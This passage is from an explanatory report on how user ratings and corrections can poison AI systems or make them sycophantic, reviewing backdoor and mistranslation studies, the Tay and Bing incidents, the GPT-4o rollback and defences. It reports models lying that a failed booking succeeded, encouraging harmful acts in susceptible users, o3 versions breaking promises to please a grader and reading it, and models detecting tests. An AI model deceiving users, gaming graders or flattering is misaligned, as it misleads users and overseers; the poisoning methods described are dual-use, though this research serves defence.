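One false claim was that an invented animal exists. The model chose this claim over a correct alternative in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the weaker version took the model from usually answering correctly to doing about as well as chance. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the effect.

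The attack also worked with false financial news, such as a sudden crash in share prices. The untrained model already picked the false headline 34% of the time. A hundred hostile ratings produced a statistically significant increase, and the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time when 10,000 ordinary ratings were mixed in.

The attack usually failed on open questions, though, which are mostly what people ask assistants. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them hostile, the model kept giving its original answers about the invented animals and the news. In a preliminary run where half of the 10,000 examples were hostile, false claims appeared in only 16% of answers.

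Insecure code was the exception. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them hostile, the model left out a security check on web connections in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it has learned about the world.

The effects were also much smaller with DPO. The false claim about the animal appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-text answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but 11% is far closer to the untrained model's 5% than to 51%. (Their wording could also mean a rise of 11 percentage points, which would still be a much weaker effect.)

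These experiments did not test the safeguards of any commercial service. One hostile rating in ten would also be a very high share for a service with millions of users. The result with one hostile rating in a hundred is more worrying, but it comes from multiple-choice questions about headlines. Still, one person could easily give 100 ratings in an afternoon.

### Hostile corrections to code

An attacker has more power over a tool that learns from edits, because they write the corrected text themselves. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, studied this in two code-writing systems that they built on their own computers from published designs.

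The first system stores users' corrections and, for each new request, adds the most similar ones to the prompt as examples. Sun and colleagues submitted 94 corrections with hidden instructions, and 88 passed the system's filters. The system retrieved at least one of these for 176 or 218 of 340 later requests, depending on the search method. But the model followed the hidden instruction in only 0.6% to 8.8% of requests. Like other stored corrections, a hostile one can take effect at once but is easy to delete.

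The second system was a small code-completion model trained on simulated user corrections over five rounds. The attack planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a certain comment in the code. Nine hostile corrections among about 85,000 in the last round made the trigger work 21% to 69% of the time, depending on the backdoor.

Sun and colleagues also tried poisoning only the first round, to see whether the backdoor would survive four rounds of clean training.

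| Hostile share of the first round | Trigger works straight afterwards | Trigger works after four clean rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 22–79% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 91–99% | 0–3% |
| 1% | 100% | 31–96% |

The paper concludes that the backdoor cannot persist, which is true of the two smaller attacks but clearly not of the largest. An attacker can also restore a faded backdoor by submitting more hostile corrections.

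### One mistranslated phrase

Translation systems are vulnerable to similar attacks. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020), Xu, Wang and colleagues made a German–English system translate "help refugees" as "stop refugees", though it still translated each word correctly on its own. In another attack, "immigrants" became "illegal immigrants". The attack succeeded on more than 60% of test sentences with 16 hostile sentence pairs among about 197,000, when the training data contained no correct translations of the targeted phrase.

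The researchers had in mind an attacker who plants hostile sentence pairs on web pages, but a translator's corrections also reach the training data as sentence pairs. The system's BLEU score stayed about the same on ordinary text and rose on sentences about the targeted subject, probably because the hostile pairs added text on that subject. A developer who relied on these scores could therefore mistake the attacker for an unusually helpful contributor.

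Other researchers poisoned systems less directly. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, did it with text in only one language, which made up 0.02% of the training set. *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that poisoning the data for a low-resource language can change translations between major languages. This is a problem for a provider, which may have the fewest reviewers for low-resource languages.

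### Does honest feedback dilute the poison?

If honest feedback dilutes poisoned feedback, a service becomes safer as it grows. Rando and Tramèr (2023) found some support for this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They studied two-stage training, in which a reward model learns from people's choices and is then used to train the chat model. Mislabelling 0.5% of the choices cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the backdoor's trigger was present. To get the backdoor into the chat model, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the choices, or roughly 2,100.

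Rando and Tramèr also suggested that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. They found that two passes through data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass with 5%. This is weak evidence, because a second pass only repeats the same examples. The size of their dataset was otherwise fixed, so the share and the number rose together.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text separately. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor, a trigger that made the models produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also fine-tuned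 an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later safety training that a commercial model receives.

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and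 never otherwise. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

Their explanation is that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned data, and training tends to link the German to the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing lists of numbers, so the link has no visible effect. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. A simple formula describes how much of the behaviour the trigger produces:

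L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the original model's resistance to learning from the task and from the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises L to 76%, while adding the same amount of unrelated data leaves it at 3%.

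Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with harmful behaviour, though the effect was smaller. When shown the trigger, a small model gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time after training only on poisoned examples, and 15.7% of the time when closely matched clean answers made up 80% of the data. With mathematics problems as the clean data, the rate was 6.0%. The experiments used small models and specially constructed data, and did not include user ratings or corrections.

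The effect of honest corrections therefore depends on what they are about. Suppose an attacker wants *trennen* ("disconnect") to become "connect" in one manufacturer's manuals. Honest corrections to recipes would probably make little difference. Honest corrections to other manufacturers' manuals might even help the attacker, by teaching the model to associate the odd translation with this manufacturer's name. Correct translations of *trennen* from the manufacturer's own manuals would work directly against the attack. Xu and colleagues measured this last effect and found that, with 16 correct examples of the targeted phrase in the training data, the attacker needed about twice as many hostile ones to reach 80% success.

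### Documented and suspected attacks

The best-documented case of users manipulating a public system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft said that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack within the first 24 hours. CNNMoney (2016) reported that Tay would repeat whatever people told it to, and that other users tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. The bot also picked up new language from its conversations. Tay is clear evidence that users can manipulate a system, but much weaker evidence that they can poison its training, because a bot can repeat a sentence without learning from it.

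Bing's translation of "Daesh", an Arabic name for Islamic State, as "Saudi Arabia" looks more like poisoning. According to Middle East Eye's *Microsoft slammed for translating 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*, a Microsoft executive in Saudi Arabia said that such an error could occur when more than 1,000 people submitted suggestions. Digital Journal's *Microsoft apologises as Bing translates ‘Daesh’ to ‘Saudi Arabia’* reports that Microsoft corrected the translation within hours of learning of it, but that the cause remained unclear.

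The evidence about Google Translate is weaker still. A columnist in the NZ Herald thought user suggestions "very likely" explained why the system had translated the Korean for "Supreme Leader" as "Mr. Squidward", a cartoon character. Taiwan News found that Google Translate turned "Down with the Communist Bandits" into a phrase about living with them. Most commenters blamed hostile volunteers, but one pointed out that the system sometimes reverses meanings by mistake. Offensive results don't prove there was an attack either. Google told Newsweek that an offensive suggestion for an Arabic word came from patterns in existing translations and users' queries.

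### How well the defences work

Limits per account stop one person from flooding the training data. The table shows how many accounts an attacker would need in order to submit as many hostile examples as four of the experiments used.

| Attack | Hostile examples | Accounts needed, limit of 20 each | Accounts needed, limit of 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, code backdoor | 9 | 1 | 2 |
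| Xu and colleagues, mistranslated phrase | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Hillel and colleagues, false headlines | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Rando and Tramèr, backdoor in the chat model | about 2,100 | 105 | 420 |

A per-account limit on corrections that is low enough to stop the smallest attacks would also discard most of the feedback from a translator who corrects hundreds of sentences a week. A better rule might limit how many times one account can make the same change, but not how many different corrections it can make. An attacker can open many accounts on a free service for almost nothing, so even a strict limit only makes an attack more work.

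Outlier detection did badly in the one direct test on feedback data. Sun and colleagues tried three published methods on poisoned code corrections. The most sensitive method flagged up to 55% of the hostile material, but also 46% of the harmless material. Another flagged hostile and honest corrections at nearly equal rates. *DPOison-VL* (2026) found that similar filters also struggled with preference data that combines images and text.

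Ratings are an especially hard case because the model wrote the answer and only the thumbs up is hostile. Honest ratings are often odd too, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes some of this noise to difficult judgments and systematic differences between annotators. Clarke and colleagues found that a batch of data that looks harmless when tested alone can plant a backdoor once it is combined with the rest. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

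**Agreement across accounts** fails if one person controls the accounts, and if the executive's explanation of the Bing error is right, even a threshold of 1,000 people did not prevent it. Choosing the voters at random is much safer. Suppose 10 of a service's 100,000 accounts are hostile, the number that Sun and colleagues estimate an attacker would need. If the service asks two randomly chosen users to confirm each correction, the chance that both are hostile is about

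(10/100,000)² = 1 in 100 million

Honest users can still approve a plausible falsehood, particularly about a subject they don't know. When users disagree about a translation, a service can also leave it in place with a warning. Google Translate can show "Contains disputed language" when users report a translation as incorrect.

Provenance records store where each correction came from, including the account, the date and the model version. They let a developer who finds one hostile correction trace the others from the same account and retrain without them, though they don't prevent poisoning. Retraining this way is more reliable than expecting later clean data to remove the backdoor, which failed in Sun and colleagues' largest attack. The records should stay separate from the text the model trains on. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing any template or tag that reveals a source, since it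 could act as a trigger, but they have not tested this.

**Training that limits each source's influence** works on the weight updates themselves. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences that choose reliable examples or weaken the effect of bad ones during training. One simple version adds up the change g_k that each account's feedback would make to the weights, shrinks it if it is larger than a limit B, and averages over all K accounts:

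update = (1/K) Σ g_k · min(1, B/‖g_k‖)

One account can move the weights by at most B/K in each step, however many corrections it submits, and ten accounts can move them by at most 10B/K. This limit works well against a flood of feedback from one account, but less well against a coordinated attack on an obscure subject, where honest users may submit nothing to counteract it. Hillel and colleagues suspect that 10,000 ordinary ratings had so little effect in their experiment because most were about other subjects, while the hostile ratings all pushed the model in the same direction.

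That makes **verified examples** of the threatened phrase or behaviour a useful addition. Xu and colleagues measured how correct pairs resist an attack, and also tried to remove one by fine-tuning a poisoned translation system on clean data, which cut the attack's average success rate to 3% or less. Developers can't write examples for every phrase, so they have to guess what an attacker will target. A translation company could reasonably start with safety instructions and the names of public figures, and the maker of a coding tool could start with the security settings that programmers most often copy without checking.

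## How learning from approval makes assistants agree too much

Users can make a shared model worse without meaning any harm, because people often approve of answers that agree with them. A model that learns from their approval may become *sycophantic*, telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or bad for them. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released and withdrew within a week in April 2025.

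### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, describes a user who asked whether it was right to save a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. ChatGPT replied that the choice wasn't wrong, "just revealing".

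By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It does not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight the ratings had.

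OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, but neither describes a test that removed only the ratings, so the incident doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

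Several checks could have caught the sycophancy before release. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this "the wrong call". That trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it mostly measured the same kind of approval that the model had just been trained on.

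OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users go well. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it had said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and offer a choice of default personalities.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

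A constructed example shows how an approval signal can change a model's answers. Someone asks whether a weak business plan is ready to show investors. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, the totals are

candid: 1.0 + 0.6w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.8w

The flattering answer wins once w is above 2. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so weakening the main reward has the same effect as strengthening approval. Suppose both weights start at 1. One team raises the weight of approval to 1.5, and another makes a change that happens to cut the weight of the main reward to 0.7. With either change alone, the ratio is at most 1.5 and the candid answer still wins. With both, the ratio is about 2.1 and the flattering answer wins, a problem that testing the changes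 one at a time would not reveal.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what further training does to such a difference. They use the exact solution that also underlies DPO, where β sets how strongly the model is penalized for departing from the old model. The table applies this solution to the business plan, assuming the old model flatters the user 20% of the time.

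| Share of flattering answers | Approval weight 1 | Approval weight 2 | Approval weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| β = 0.2 | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| β = 0.1 | 3% | 20% | 65% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.5% | 20% | 93% |

At a weight of 3, the flattering answer scores 3.0 and the candid one 2.8. That small difference makes flattery the normal response when training lets the model move far from its starting point. At a weight of 1, the same training nearly eliminates flattery.

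Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can cause this increase even if agreeing answers score lower on average. In their experiments, rewards commonly favoured agreement, and the size and sign of the reward difference between agreeing and other answers predicted whether the model would come to agree more or less.

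### How much people prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues popularized the idea that human feedback causes sycophancy. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one, and models trained to predict their preferences sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher too.

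Agreeing with a true claim isn't sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether the agreement that people preferred was inappropriate. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from paid workers, 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena users, and 1.5 points in a dataset built to represent people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

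Users' invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people were a worrying exception. For these, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 points among the paid workers and −2.3 points in the international dataset. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a thumbs-up button, because its voters are ordinary users of an open website.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training is the main cause. They tested three families of small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was already there after fine-tuning on model answers, before any preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. They conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more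 than users' preferences.

In general, this result doesn't rule out approval signals as a cause of excessive agreement. Other models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. The preference data in these open models also didn't come from live user ratings that had just been given more weight.

### Models that learn whom to please

Training on approval can teach a model habits worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. Simulated users rated its answers, the researchers trained it on the ratings, and the users then rated the new version's answers in another round.

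In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to give users the encouragement they wanted for drug use, theft or violence.

Few real users would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy test again with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The rest rated sound advice highly. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept advising everyone else properly. It could tell the two groups apart because each conversation began with a description of the user's character. The effect remained when the descriptions no longer called those users gullible.

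The experiment shows that good feedback from 98% of users may not protect the other 2%. It doesn't measure how common harmful feedback is, because the researchers designed these users to reward harmful answers. A per-account limit on ratings wouldn't help, since no one is submitting an unusually large number of them.

Hiding personal information from the model may only spread the harm across more users, with less harm to each. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studied a model trained for empathy with a mixture of users whose type it could not see. The model became more likely to endorse everyone's behaviour, although it could still distinguish users who were at fault from those who weren't.

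Models can also learn to please automated graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents said that the automated grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

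The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that would let them finish a coding task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users on coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is wrong.

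That grader was a program, so these results don't show a model flattering users. They suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to look for whatever earns a reward. If the reward comes from a thumbs-up button, the same tendency would favour anything that makes people press it, though Højmark and colleagues did not test this.

### Agreement without retraining

Information about the user, stored in a memory, can also make a model more agreeable without changing its weights. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. They then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from posts by people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

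The table shows how often this happened when the model had no context, and how many percentage points that rate changed when the model received either a student's full chat history or a short profile drawn from it.

| Model | No context | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
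| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of their effect. Unrelated conversations also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, so the increase doesn't always depend on information about the user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and found a smaller average effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, which suggests that the content of the profile matters. When a long conversation about science and coding came between the profile and the question,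 the profile added only 3.9 points.

Turning conversations into short notes may be part of the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems with plain chat histories and found more sycophancy with the memory systems, much of it from the step that extracts the notes. This may be because a note such as "the user thinks *Netz* means mains" keeps the user's claim but drops the assistant's explanation that the word's meaning depends on the subject.

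*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes how an assistant can accept a user's claim, write it into the user's profile and rely on it in a later chat, where the original conversation is no longer visible. A mistaken correction can therefore affect the assistant's answers to that user for months without reaching the training data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases in its own product, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

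### When the user corrects a right answer

Users sometimes "correct" an answer that was right. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, report that in earlier studies, chat models abandoned between 10% and 80% of their correct answers after an objection such as "Are you sure?", depending on the model and the wording. Naming a different answer usually has more effect than expressing doubt. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), every model configuration did worse when users offered wrong suggestions, and the most harmful suggestion came with a plausible but wrong justification produced by another model.

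A model may be right to change its answer when a user objects, since the user may be correct. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models changed their answers more often when the original answer was wrong. A plain "that's wrong" can therefore help, as it did in the tests of chat feedback. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between good and bad changes depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. With space to reason, the model can respond to the objection by checking its work.

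As assistants improve, a larger share of users' objections are mistaken. Suppose users object to 5% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones (both rates are invented). If the assistant is right 90% of the time, users will make 45 mistaken objections and 60 justified ones per 1,000 answers. If it is right 98% of the time, they will make 49 mistaken objections and 12 justified ones. A developer who treats every objection as a valid correction would then be wrong about four times out of five.

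Suppose an assistant gives the right answer, the user objects, the assistant switches to a wrong answer, and the user says thanks. Exchanges like this could easily enter the training data. A program that turns complaints into preference pairs would label the wrong answer as the better one, unless a filter caught it.

The evidence is contradictory on whether training makes models more likely to abandon an answer when someone objects. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of five families of small models on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers objected without giving a reason or another answer, models that had only been pretrained largely kept their answers, and every later version abandoned its answers more often than the model it came from. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions abandoned answers they had strongly favoured almost as readily as those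 they had barely favoured, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

Yang and colleagues found that models often abandoned right answers at every stage of training. On mathematical and medical questions, models that had only been pretrained did so in 59% to 78% of cases, and finished models did so in 43% to 68%. Preference training lowered the rate in two model families and raised it by 3.3 points in the third. Differences between the tests could explain why these results disagree with those of Yao and colleagues. Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and challenged them with a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with invented arguments or citations, while Yao and colleagues asked for single-letter answers. Neither group trained a model specifically on users' mistaken corrections, so it is still unknown how much harm such training does.

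### What an answer can be checked against

Translation seems less exposed to this problem because an edit can be checked against the source text. If a user changes "before opening the casing" to "after opening the casing", anyone who reads German can see that *vor* in the source means "before", however satisfied the user is. There is no such text to check when someone asks a chat assistant whether they treated a friend badly.

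But the contrast is between claims that can be checked without relying on approval and claims that can't, and both kinds occur in translation and in chat. The German sentence doesn't determine whether to write "housing" or "casing", so a translation system that learns style can learn that choice only from approval. In chat, a program can run code, check a calculation or look up a dose. Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction. They attribute a reward's tilt towards agreement to bad specification if the reward comes from a unit test or a proof checker, and to what people preferred if it comes from their preferences.

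A standard also helps only if someone applies it. The adaptive systems in the translation trials learned from the translator's final text and never checked it against the source, so they would have learned "after" as readily as "before". Tests of code can be incomplete too, and Højmark and colleagues describe versions of o3 that searched for the grading program and read it. Passing the tests also doesn't show whether the user's plan for the software makes sense, so an assistant can still flatter the user about the plan.

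### Taste and accuracy

Some people would object that an assistant that adapts to its users is doing what they want. The people who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI pointed out that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) write in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers label answers as sycophantic without studying how people perceive them. Jain and colleagues, who are worried about sycophancy, warn that eliminating it entirely could also remove personalisation and empathy that people value.

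This is a good argument for letting users control tone, length, format and terminology, but a weaker one for learning from their approval of factual claims, because they may not know that an answer has misled them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had novices solve problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. Participants largely failed to notice the sycophancy, and some blamed their own questions when the more sycophantic chatbot gave them no alternatives. One participant with a mistaken theory rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted them. If used for training, that rating would count against the better answer.

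A practical test of whether an answer should depend on the user is to imagine two people asking the same question. If one likes bullet points and the other likes long paragraphs, the assistant should format their answers differently. If one has a nut allergy, that person may need a different recipe. But if they differ only in whether they believe a drug is safe, the assistant should give both of them the same facts. A user can ask for bad news in gentle words, but the wording is inaccurate if the user no longer learns that the news is bad.

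Personal advice is harder to divide this way because there may be no agreed answer. An assistant may reasonably disagree with the majority of Reddit users about a family quarrel. It is easier to justify asking the assistant to mention how the other person might see the quarrel, whichever side it takes.

### How well the remedies work

Training on **long-term satisfaction** is attractive because some flattery and deception eventually disappoints users. The traveller with the imaginary booking, for example, will find out at the airport. But a delayed rating reflects only the mistakes that users discover, and the novices mostly discovered none. OpenAI announced this remedy in its two accounts but gave no results. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether it helped or hurt. They expect better long-term training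 to make manipulation more effective if users can still be manipulated.

**A separate reward for accuracy** has better support in theory. In the business-plan example, the developer could require a score of at least 0.8 on the main reward before counting approval. The flattering answer would then lose at any approval weight. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. With an approval weight of 3, that penalty would be 0.2 and flattery would stay at 20%. In practice, the developer needs a reliable way to recognise when the user's belief is false.

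If a language model provides the accuracy score, its instructions can reintroduce excessive agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on 20 such sets of rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained on rules that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values showed no consistent pattern.

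Training on tasks with verifiable answers doesn't fully solve the problem either. In one of the model families that Yang and colleagues tested, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came during a final stage of this training.

Filtering the feedback helped in some of the experiments by Williams and colleagues and backfired in others. When a second model removed conversations in which the assistant had lied about a booking, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the total.

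**Instructions not to be sycophantic** are quick to add, and OpenAI used them as a stopgap on the Sunday night, but their effect varies. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added such an instruction to questions that included a user's belief and found that it did not consistently protect correct answers across Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out of factual questions, which is a plausible way to limit the effect of memory. Their results without a profile show what a developer might gain, but they did not test a system that decides when to use one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests such decisions, including when an assistant should ignore, limit, update or use what it remembers.

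Sycophancy tests before release would probably have given OpenAI a clearer warning than its testers' unease. But general tests can miss harmful behaviour that affects only a few users. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on a model that had learned to manipulate 2% of its users, and it scored no worse than before training. Adding safety data improved other harmful models' scores but did not fix their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also found models that detected a test and gave the answer they predicted the testers wanted.

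The tests therefore need to include memories, long conversations and the kinds of users whose feedback went into training. They also need to measure whether the assistant resists valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer under pressure from correcting a wrong one when given evidence, and warns that suppressing the first can impair the second. A translation assistant should keep "before" when a user simply insists on "after", but change "net" to "mains" when the user points out that the manual is about electricity.
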